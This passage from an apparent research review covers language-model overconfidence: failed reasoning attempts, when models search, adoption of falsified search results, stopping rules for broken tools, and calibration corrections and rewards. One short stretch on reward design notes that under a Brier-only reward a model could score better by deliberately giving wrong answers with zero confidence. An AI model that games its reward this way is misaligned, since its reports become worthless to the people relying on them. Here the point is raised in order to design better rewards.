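On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, though the rank correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.30 for five models. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people gave up after a few edits to the grid, and others failed after working for a long time. The estimated differences were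 in the same direction on a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations.

The pattern was less clear on Cortes, a set of problems about relations between items. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. Wang still found a difference between the groups in a joint analysis of the problems they shared, but each model made only five to eight errors.

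If overconfidence made models stop early, their failed attempts would tend to be short, which doesn't fit the long failures on H-ARC. Failed attempts there also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length. If these phrases reflect doubt, the models detected a problem but kept working in a way that didn't solve it, which is a failure of control. But the study didn't measure confidence, and the phrases may just be habitual wording.

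A long failed attempt isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model has to decide whether to continue before anyone knows the outcome. The data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so they compare different models that succeeded and failed on the same puzzle. They can't show whether any one model reasons for longer when it is going to fail.

Wang proposes testing this more directly by randomly assigning token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem, then measuring how the chance of success changes with the limit. If accuracy keeps rising, long attempts are worthwhile on average even though many fail. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer, the extra tokens are wasted. Recording confidence at each limit would also show whether the model predicts an improvement that doesn't occur, or continues despite predicting none.

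## Skipping retrieval and trusting what it returns

Reasoning longer won't help a model find out who won an election held after its training ended. It has to search. The model first judges whether it already knows the answer, then decides whether to search. If it searches, it judges the results, then answers or searches again. Overconfidence can affect each step. A model that is too sure of an outdated name may never search. If it does search, it may trust the first result too much, or expect a sixth query to succeed after five have failed.

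### How overconfidence hides the need to search

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, measured how well five models judged whether they knew an answer. The models ranged from Vicuna, a small open model, to GPT-4. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. Each model gave an answer and stated whether it was certain.

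The study defines overconfidence as the share of all answers that were certain but wrong, and conservativeness as the share that were uncertain but right. If a certain answer counts as a confidence of 1 and an uncertain one as 0, the difference between these shares is the ordinary signed gap:

$$\text{overconfidence} - \text{conservativeness} = \text{share certain} - \text{share correct}.$$

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was certain of 81.1% of its answers, but only 49.0% of all its answers were right. It was certain but wrong on 36.7% of them, and uncertain but right on only 4.6%.

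Because of this overconfidence, a gate that searched only when GPT-4 was uncertain would have skipped 72% of the questions that the model got wrong. Vicuna was right on 26.3% of the questions but uncertain on only 2.8%, so the gate would hardly ever have searched for it.

Ni and colleagues then tried several prompts to reduce overconfidence. In "Punish", they warned the model that it would be punished for being certain of a wrong answer, and in "Explain", they asked it to give its reasons. They tested the prompts on 500 questions from Natural Questions, giving the model one retrieved document whenever it was uncertain. The table shows results with the better of their two ordinary retrievers.

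| Model | Prompt | Questions that triggered retrieval | Accuracy before retrieval | Accuracy after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | Plain | 14.6% | 35.2% | 41.4% |
| LLaMA2 | Punish | 71.4% | 27.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 13.6% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 | Punish | 21.0% | 53.8% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 | Explain | 20.8% | 66.6% | 68.8% |

The clearest evidence that reducing overconfidence helps retrieval comes from LLaMA2. The warning made its answers without retrieval worse, but the model retrieved so much more often that its final accuracy rose by 10.8 points, nearly to the 53.4% it reached by always retrieving. GPT-4 with "Explain" came within a point of its always-retrieve accuracy (69.8%) with about a fifth of the retrievals. But its answers were already 7.4 points better before retrieval, so the prompt's advantage came from better answers rather than better choices about when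 to search.

Lowering confidence alone isn't enough. When a third prompt challenged LLaMA2's answers, the model became uncertain about 97% of them, so a gate would have retrieved for nearly every question. Always retrieving can reduce accuracy if the retriever is poor. With a keyword retriever whose top document was relevant only 26% of the time, always retrieving cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 46.8% to 22.8%, while retrieving only when ChatGPT was uncertain kept it at 44.8%.

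### Failing to search

Some newer models are much more reliable at recognising an obvious need to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models with their vendors' built-in search. Half of the questions were textbook questions that any capable model should be able to answer from memory. The other half asked about facts in news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and for only 2 of 200 textbook questions.

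The test uses two extremes, which probably makes the decision easier than usual. A question about a recent event often contains a clue that the answer is new, but a question about who runs a company may not, and the model may have a confident but outdated answer. Deliberately impaired models were also most overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated.

With search available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered 83% of the news questions correctly. Even if they got every question wrong when they didn't search, they still got at least 7% of the questions wrong after searching. Better decisions about when to search would not have prevented those errors.

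Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined the need for a tool by each model's own performance, since a strong model may know an answer that a weaker one has to look up. Four models either missed a necessary tool call or made a needless one on 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Because these figures combine both errors, they don't show how often the models failed to search. They suggest that a model's choices are less reliable when the need for a tool is less obvious than in the news test.

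Cheng and colleagues also separated a model's internal signal that a tool is needed from the act of calling one, and found that some failures arose between the two. A missed search is therefore not always a sign of overconfidence, because the model may answer from memory even when that signal is present.

*Search Wisely* (2025) instead attributes both missed and needless searches to models' poor awareness of what they know. In four versions of a small search model, responses were more often correct when the model was more confident in its search queries, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to their words. But a model can be confident in the wording of a query without knowing whether the search is necessary.

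### Searching for every question

Training can also produce a model that always searches. Search-R1 trains a model with access to a search engine and rewards it for correct final answers. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published Search-R1 version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

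To score search decisions, Lin and colleagues check whether the model can answer each question without searching. If it can, the right decision is to skip the search. Precision is the share of skipped searches that were in fact unnecessary, and recall is the share of unnecessary searches that the model skipped. The decision score combines them:

$$F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

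Search-R1 never skipped a search, so its recall and score were both 0. A model that never searches has perfect recall. If it can answer 27.6% of questions, its precision is 0.276 and its score should be about 0.43. The paper lists 27.6% as the score for such a model, but that is only its precision. This error understates the scores of models that never search but doesn't affect Search-R1's 0.

Search-R1's score of 0 doesn't show that it was underconfident or that its decisions were poor. It answered 39.4% of questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for a model trained without search. Its reward also had no penalty for searching, so under the decision rule it should search whenever that raises its chance of answering correctly at all. In the experiment by You and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt stated a penalty for using help, and the models largely ignored it. *SAAS* (2026) also links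 frequent searching to rewards for correct answers. During training, its model came to search by default and to repeat searches after it had enough information to answer.

Penalising searches, the obvious correction, can make a model search too little. Lin and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each search. They compared it with their own method, AdaSearch, which trains the ability to answer separately from the decision to search.

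In the first stage of AdaSearch, the model answers each training question both from memory and with search, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. In the second stage, the researchers sample several answers from memory for each question and label the question "yes" if at least half are correct and "no" otherwise. The model then learns to reason about whether it can answer from memory and to predict the label. When a user asks a question, the model first predicts the label, then receives an instruction either to answer from memory or to search.

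The table shows averages over seven sets of questions for Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller version of the same model.

| Training | Correct answers | Decision score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

AdaSearch made better decisions about when to search than the simple penalty did, and it gave more correct answers. But when it decided that it could answer from memory, it was right only 45.1% of the time (its precision). Strict marking, which rejects correct answers with different wording, may explain part of this, but the model still seems to have remained overconfident about what it knew. With the simple penalty, nearly two-thirds of the answers given without searching were wrong.

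With Qwen2.5-3B and a similar Llama model, AdaSearch used 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1, but its accuracy was 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points lower. This trade is worthwhile only if the searches saved per question are worth more than about 2% of the value of a correct answer. Neither the decision score nor the training labels account for how likely a search is to succeed, so both count searching as the right choice even when neither memory nor search can answer the question.

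A needless search can also make the answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. The problem was worse in reasoning models and when the search returned irrelevant text. Models were much better at declining when the results contained evidence against an answer.

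### Trusting the results

After a search, a model can answer from the short extracts on the results page or open the pages themselves. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), seven model configurations received the same search results and answered without opening any page in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases. Search raised every configuration's accuracy at checking claims, by 27 to 42 points. But answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Citations that didn't support the answer were also more common, at 6.4% against 2.3%. Some of the difference may come from weaker models opening fewer pages. Relying on extracts could be a habit or a way to save time, so it doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

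Opening a page doesn't help if the page is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 418 factual questions and live web search. They replaced the correct answer in the search results with a plausible false one. On average, the models adopted the false answer 68.0% of the time. They adopted it 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted it about half the time overall, and 33.3–40.0% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

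A model often has good reason to adopt a search result, since its stored answer may be out of date, but it has less reason to do so when the fact can't change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when given altered search results. The models still adopted the false answer 12.6% of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

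In these cases, the models relied too much on the source and too little on their own knowledge, so general advice to be less confident could make the problem worse. Ni and colleagues found that models relied less on a supplied document when they were more certain of their own answer. High confidence can help a model reject a false document, but it can also lead the model to keep a wrong answer when the document is correct.

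Some models noticed the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. In a test of six models, telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of false answers only from 75.4% to 70.0%. The instruction didn't reduce their accuracy when the search results were correct.

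Errors can also arise in the search itself, before the model has any retrieved text to trust. *Look It Up* (2025) examined samples of wrong answers that models gave after using built-in search. The main problems were badly worded queries and poor choices of source, rather than mistakes in turning the retrieved text into an answer.

### Querying a source that has failed

A model also has to decide when to stop searching. *AutoSearch* (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B perform a fixed number of searches for each question. On Natural Questions, one search gave nearly the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts, accuracy rose until the third search and then fell. A fixed limit will therefore be too low for some questions and too high for others.

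If a source returns nothing useful, the chance that the next search will work matters more than the number of searches so far. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with HotpotQA questions and a small collection of documents for each. An agent could take eight actions, such as searching or answering. In some runs the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. In others the search tool recovered after one to three failures, so stopping at the first bad result would have been a mistake.

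After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. The seven agents recognised a broken tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time. Most could also recognise useful results, so they weren't rejecting everything. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped using the tool and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

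Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued, so overconfidence in further searching could explain this behaviour in its case. That explanation doesn't fit the other small models, whose main failure was in control, because they didn't act on their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at only 267 of the 2,443 points where its estimates favoured answering.

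The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which might have made further searching seem harmless. When a new prompt included both facts, the small models answered more often, but mostly on their last action. With the limit doubled to 16, the models waited until the sixteenth action to answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step to find out whether they were responding to failed searches or just to how long they had been working. One group had seen only useless results. The other had just seen a useless result but had found something useful earlier. If accumulated failures led agents to stop, the first group should have stopped more often. In all four open models, that group stopped less often, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

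Prompts did little to change this. Some models partly followed a written instruction to answer after five useless results, while others answered early regardless of the results. Small models that were shown a running count of useless results didn't use it to decide when to stop. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was broken. But it also gave up too soon on 47% of questions for which the tool would have recovered after two failures, answering before it saw any real result.

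A gate in the surrounding software worked better. After the model judged five results in a row useless, the gate allowed it only to answer. Averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery, this raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5, which had partly adjusted to the evidence without the gate, improved from 40% to 51% when the tool stayed broken, but its average gain over all six patterns wasn't statistically significant. The limit of five suited tools that recovered within three failures. If a source takes longer to recover, the same gate could stop the model just before a search would have worked.

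### How searching can inflate confidence

Searching can also change a model's confidence in its final answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with code execution, using Qwen2.5-3B. They tested the model without the tool, with a prompt that let it use the tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it. They tested search on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and code execution on three sets of mathematics problems.

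They measured the model's average stated confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. Using the same questions in each condition prevents changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison. Each table cell gives this confidence first, then the model's accuracy on the whole test.

| Tool | Test | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 87.9%, 15.5% | 90.1%, 34.3% | 94.8%, 43.1% |
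| Search | HotpotQA | 85.9%, 18.7% | 91.1%, 22.4% | 96.7%, 27.4% |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 96.8%, 12.2% | 91.5%, 4.4% | 86.8%, 18.2% |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 96.8%, 15.7% | 90.4%, 5.8% | 87.9%, 19.8% |
| Code | MATH-500 | 97.1%, 63.4% | 91.3%, 48.6% | 89.0%, 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools give different feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, which shows the model that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns text, which usually shares words with the query even when it doesn't answer the question. The model may then treat the search itself as a check on its answer.

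This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were factual and the code problems were mathematical, so the type of question changed along with the tool. The model was also almost completely confident on mathematics before it had any tool, so its confidence had little room to rise. With code, the model was still 87–89% confident in wrong answers after training.

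Code may give little protection when a program runs normally but returns a wrong value. Yang and colleagues tested this by altering the numbers that a code tool returned on arithmetic problems. Models adopted the false result 35.5% of the time when the error was fairly small, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without the tool. In a comparison of six models, they adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned them and 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that models may trust a number more because a tool produced it.

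To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and its stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The positive numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence affects the reward. A correct answer earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. This gap is meant to fix a problem with a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. Under that reward, any answer with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty by giving poor answers with zero confidence. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with the simpler reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell from 43.1%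 to 22.3%.

With the new reward, ECE fell to 0.303 and accuracy rose to 45.5%. ECE also fell in every other combination of three models and three tests, and accuracy never dropped by more than 0.7 points. But the reward encourages accurate confidence only if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}.$$

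With $\beta_1$ twice as large as $\beta_2$, a model with an even chance of being right would do best to state 67% confidence.

### When search improves calibration

Higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't always widen the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because search can also make more answers right. If Qwen2.5-3B was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its gap on Natural Questions without search was roughly 72 points. After training to search, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528, so the gap was at most 53 points. On HotpotQA, where search improved accuracy much less, the same assumption gives a gap of about 67 points without search. ECE after training was 0.699, so the gap probably narrowed little, if at all.

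Whether search improves calibration can depend on the quality of the source. On a set of short factual questions, Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-3B was right 34.8% of the time when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.610. With live web search, it was right 76.2% of the time, so even if it had been completely certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only about 24 points.

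Forecasting gives evidence from stronger models. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict the outcomes of 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life. The models forecast with and without web search, which could return only pages from before the forecast date. The study scored them against the market price:

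$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the market}}.$$

Search raised the average skill of each of the ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. The largest gains came just before the markets closed, perhaps because more relevant news was available by then. Since the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, the gains don't show that calibration alone improved. Lee and colleagues also cite Lacombe and colleagues, who found that search improved calibration. Like their result on longer reasoning, this finding is only indirect evidence of how well models judge their own answers.

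However, search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political markets, GPT-5.2's skill was −0.005 without search, nearly matching the market, but −0.484 with search. The size of this drop is uncertain because the study has no confidence intervals and only 30 markets per subject.

Even if search narrows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, it can make the remaining errors harder to catch. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence on the questions it always got wrong was 87.9% without search and 94.8% after it was trained to search. A system that rechecks answers with confidence below 90% would recheck a wrong answer given at 87.9% but accept one given at 94.8%.

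## Bringing stated confidence into line with accuracy

Developers can correct overconfidence without changing the model by rescaling the confidence it reports. They can also change the prompt, sample several answers or retrain the model. Any of these methods can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy without changing the model's choices between fast and slow strategies, so a better calibration score alone is not evidence that those choices have improved.

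### Rescaling the number

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence $c$ by a constant $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. A $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5. A researcher picks the $T$ that best fits a set of answers already marked right or wrong, on questions like those the system will face. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this one-parameter method was often the most effective correction for image and document classifiers.

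Of the 100 answers used earlier to compare calibration scores, 60 had a confidence of 0.95, and 70% of those were right. The other 40 had a confidence of 0.70, and 45% were right. Setting $T = 3.5$ lowers the two confidences to 0.70 and 0.56, which reduces ECE from 0.25 to about 0.045. The second group's confidence is still above its 45% accuracy because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence of 0.70 below 0.5.

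Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, adds a constant and so removes that limit:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

With $a = 0.50$ and $b = -0.62$, the two confidences become 0.70 and 0.45, which match the accuracies.

Without assuming a formula, isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function closest, in squared distance, to the right-or-wrong marks. The usual algorithm sorts the marked answers by confidence, calculates the accuracy at each level, and merges neighbouring levels wherever the higher confidence has the lower accuracy. In this invented example, the model gave ten answers at each of five confidence levels.

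| Stated confidence | Right out of 10 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 9 | 0.90 |

Answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 were right less often than those at 0.70, so the algorithm merges the two levels and assigns both of them the combined accuracy, 11 out of 20.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, fitted all three corrections to the stated confidence of eleven small open models. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each correction used 200 marked questions per task. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling, 0.030 with Platt scaling and 0.028 with isotonic regression.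 In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature hit the limit of the search because the model's confidence stayed above 0.5 while its accuracy was below 0.5. The paper's text reports that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved every combination, but its results contain one exception, Qwen2.5-14B on science, whose ECE was already only 0.023.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

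Fewer marked answers may be enough. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) corrected the token-probability confidence of five open models on mathematics problems, and about 50 marked answers helped substantially. The hardest set of problems needed the fewest, since a small sample of easy problems contains hardly any of the confident errors needed to fit the correction.

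### Why rescaling can't improve the ranking

Let $g$ be any correction that always gives a higher confidence a higher corrected value, as temperature scaling does. Then for any threshold $t$,

$$c_i \geq t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(c_i) \geq g(t).$$

Every set of answers that a gate could accept after the correction, it could also have accepted before, with a different threshold. AUROC and the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered depend only on those sets, so neither can change. (Token probabilities over three or more options are a partial exception. Temperature scaling then also takes account of how the remaining probability is spread, which can reorder some questions.)

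Isotonic regression never reverses the order of answers either, but it can give the same confidence to answers that previously differed. In the table, a gate can no longer separate the answers at 0.70 from those at 0.80. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, so that a gate could not distinguish between any of the answers.

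Rescaling can still improve choices, because a confidence threshold then corresponds to the same level of accuracy. In the earlier example, where the threshold is 0.65, temperature scaling lowers the confidence of the 40 weaker answers from 0.70 to 0.56, so they go to the slow strategy and the average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.68. A developer could have got the same result by raising the threshold on the original labels to 0.80, but would have had to find a new threshold each time the penalties changed.

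A threshold chosen before the correction has to be reset afterward. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 47.9, which compressed values between 0.5 and 1.0 into the range 0.50 to 0.62. A threshold left at 0.70 would send every question to the slow strategy.

Shen also tested letting the model choose between answering and deferring to a person. Shen used a statistical bound on the 200 marked questions to set a confidence threshold that should keep the error rate below 20%. Qwen2.5-14B then answered 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% when it answered everything. Only three of the 22 combinations qualified for any threshold at the 20% limit, and none did at 10%. A threshold on uncorrected confidence could have selected the same answers,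 so the result supports setting thresholds carefully more than it supports rescaling. The experiment scored only the questions the model answered, so it did not measure the benefits or drawbacks of deferring the rest.

### New kinds of question

A correction is based on how often a model was right at each confidence level on one set of questions, so it is wrong for another set where those rates differ. Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on Shen's science questions (a temperature of 0.97) but a large one on TruthfulQA (8.94). When Shen reused thresholds from the science questions on TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Using a separate temperature for each task cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near 30 because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

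Ma and colleagues found that the direction of the transfer matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic correction fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE by 0.209 on GSMHard, a harder version of the same problems. A correction fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. The model answered 35% of the hard problems and 82% of the ordinary ones correctly, so a correction learned on the hard problems probably made its stated confidence far too low on the ordinary ones.

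Rescaling can also correct too little. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence when the test questions differed from those used to fit the temperature. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that the method is ineffective when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the remaining differences are mostly noise.

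### Asking for confidence without an answer

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE) changes the prompt and needs no marked answers. The model first sees ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then asks for the answers. AFCE produced the finding that Claude 3 Sonnet was much less overconfident about expert physics when it only estimated its score. Xu and colleagues compared AFCE with asking for a confidence level alongside each answer, and with asking the model to answer ten questions and then estimate its score. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over three subjects at three levels of difficulty.

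| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimate after ten answers | AFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

Claude's reduction from the first column to the last was 58.4%, and GPT-4o's was about 43%. The paper attributes the 58.4% reduction to GPT-4o because its column of averages swaps the two models.

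The improvement came from hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 points with the ordinary prompt to 16.1 with AFCE. On high-school biology, an easy subject for the model, its ECE rose from 2.9 to 6.1, and the other two models' ECE rose by 8 to 9 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AFCE can cause underconfidence on easy tasks. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 25% with AFCE and its accuracy was 36%, compared with 87% confidence and 31% accuracy with the ordinary prompt. The reported ECE of 6 points for AFCE can't be correct, since average confidence and accuracy differ by 11 points, but that gap is still far smaller than the ordinary prompt's 56.

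Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but they don't establish how. Models' bias towards their own answers may contribute, and AFCE gives them no answer to favour. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options on multiple-choice questions. The ratings should have totalled 100%, but they totalled 198% to 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and 135% to 243% when it presented each as the user's.

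Because each estimate covers ten questions at once, it is suited to choosing between fast and slow strategies only for a whole batch, such as a set of expert chemistry problems. Groups of five gave similar results, but Xu and colleagues did not test single questions. They measured calibration but did not use the estimates to choose a strategy.

The wording of a prompt can also introduce error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. The rewording moved the stated confidence of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A gate at that threshold would have treated those answers differently depending on the wording.

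### Agreement among repeated answers

Agreement-based confidence, here the share of $K$ further answers that match the first, needs neither marked answers nor access to token probabilities. If the true rate of agreement is $a$, the sampling error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{K}}.$$

If a model gives a particular answer at a rate of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with forty, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. More samples reduce the uncertainty about how often the model gives that answer, but not about whether the answer is right.

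Meyer and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 99 TriviaQA questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered with a confidence level, then answered three more times. Stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.937 against 0.790 for Sonnet. All three extra answers matched the first in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so accepting only unanimous answers would have let through 6 of the 17 errors. Averaging the two measures brought no reliable gain.

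These figures are rough because there were so few errors. They also reverse the result from the DMC experiments, where GPT-3.5's agreement was a better guide than its stated confidence. The newer models may report confidence better, or TriviaQA may be too easy to show where agreement helps.

Agreement has a further drawback for a gate, because the extra answers use computation before the gate has decided anything. If a slow strategy takes as much computation as four quick answers, checking a quick answer with three more takes as much as always running the slow strategy. The check adds comparatively little when the slow strategy takes as much as fifty quick answers. Meyer and colleagues recommend confidence signals as a trigger for outside verification, but they tested only how well the signals predicted errors, not whether acting on them led to better answers.

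### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for correctness alone is indifferent to stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

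$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $q = p$, so for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 at a confidence of 1. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward also favours accuracy.

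With the Brier penalty alone, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering honestly. The wrong answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.24 for a 60% chance. A logarithmic penalty is too severe even when combined with the reward for correctness. An honest answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, again less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

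*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a general version of this reward, with weight $\alpha$ on correctness and $1-\alpha$ on calibration. For any $\alpha$ below 1, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. But if $\alpha$ is below one half, an answer that is sure to be wrong can earn more than one with a small chance of being right. Damani and colleagues weight the two terms equally, which is the smallest weight on correctness that avoids this problem.

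These results describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. When Xuan and colleagues used the same reward, the accuracy of their small search model fell by nearly half, perhaps because a better answer does not increase the reward once stated confidence has dropped to zero.

Damani and colleagues did not see such a fall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs, and varied how many of the eight were relevant. The table compares their method with two others. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

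| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

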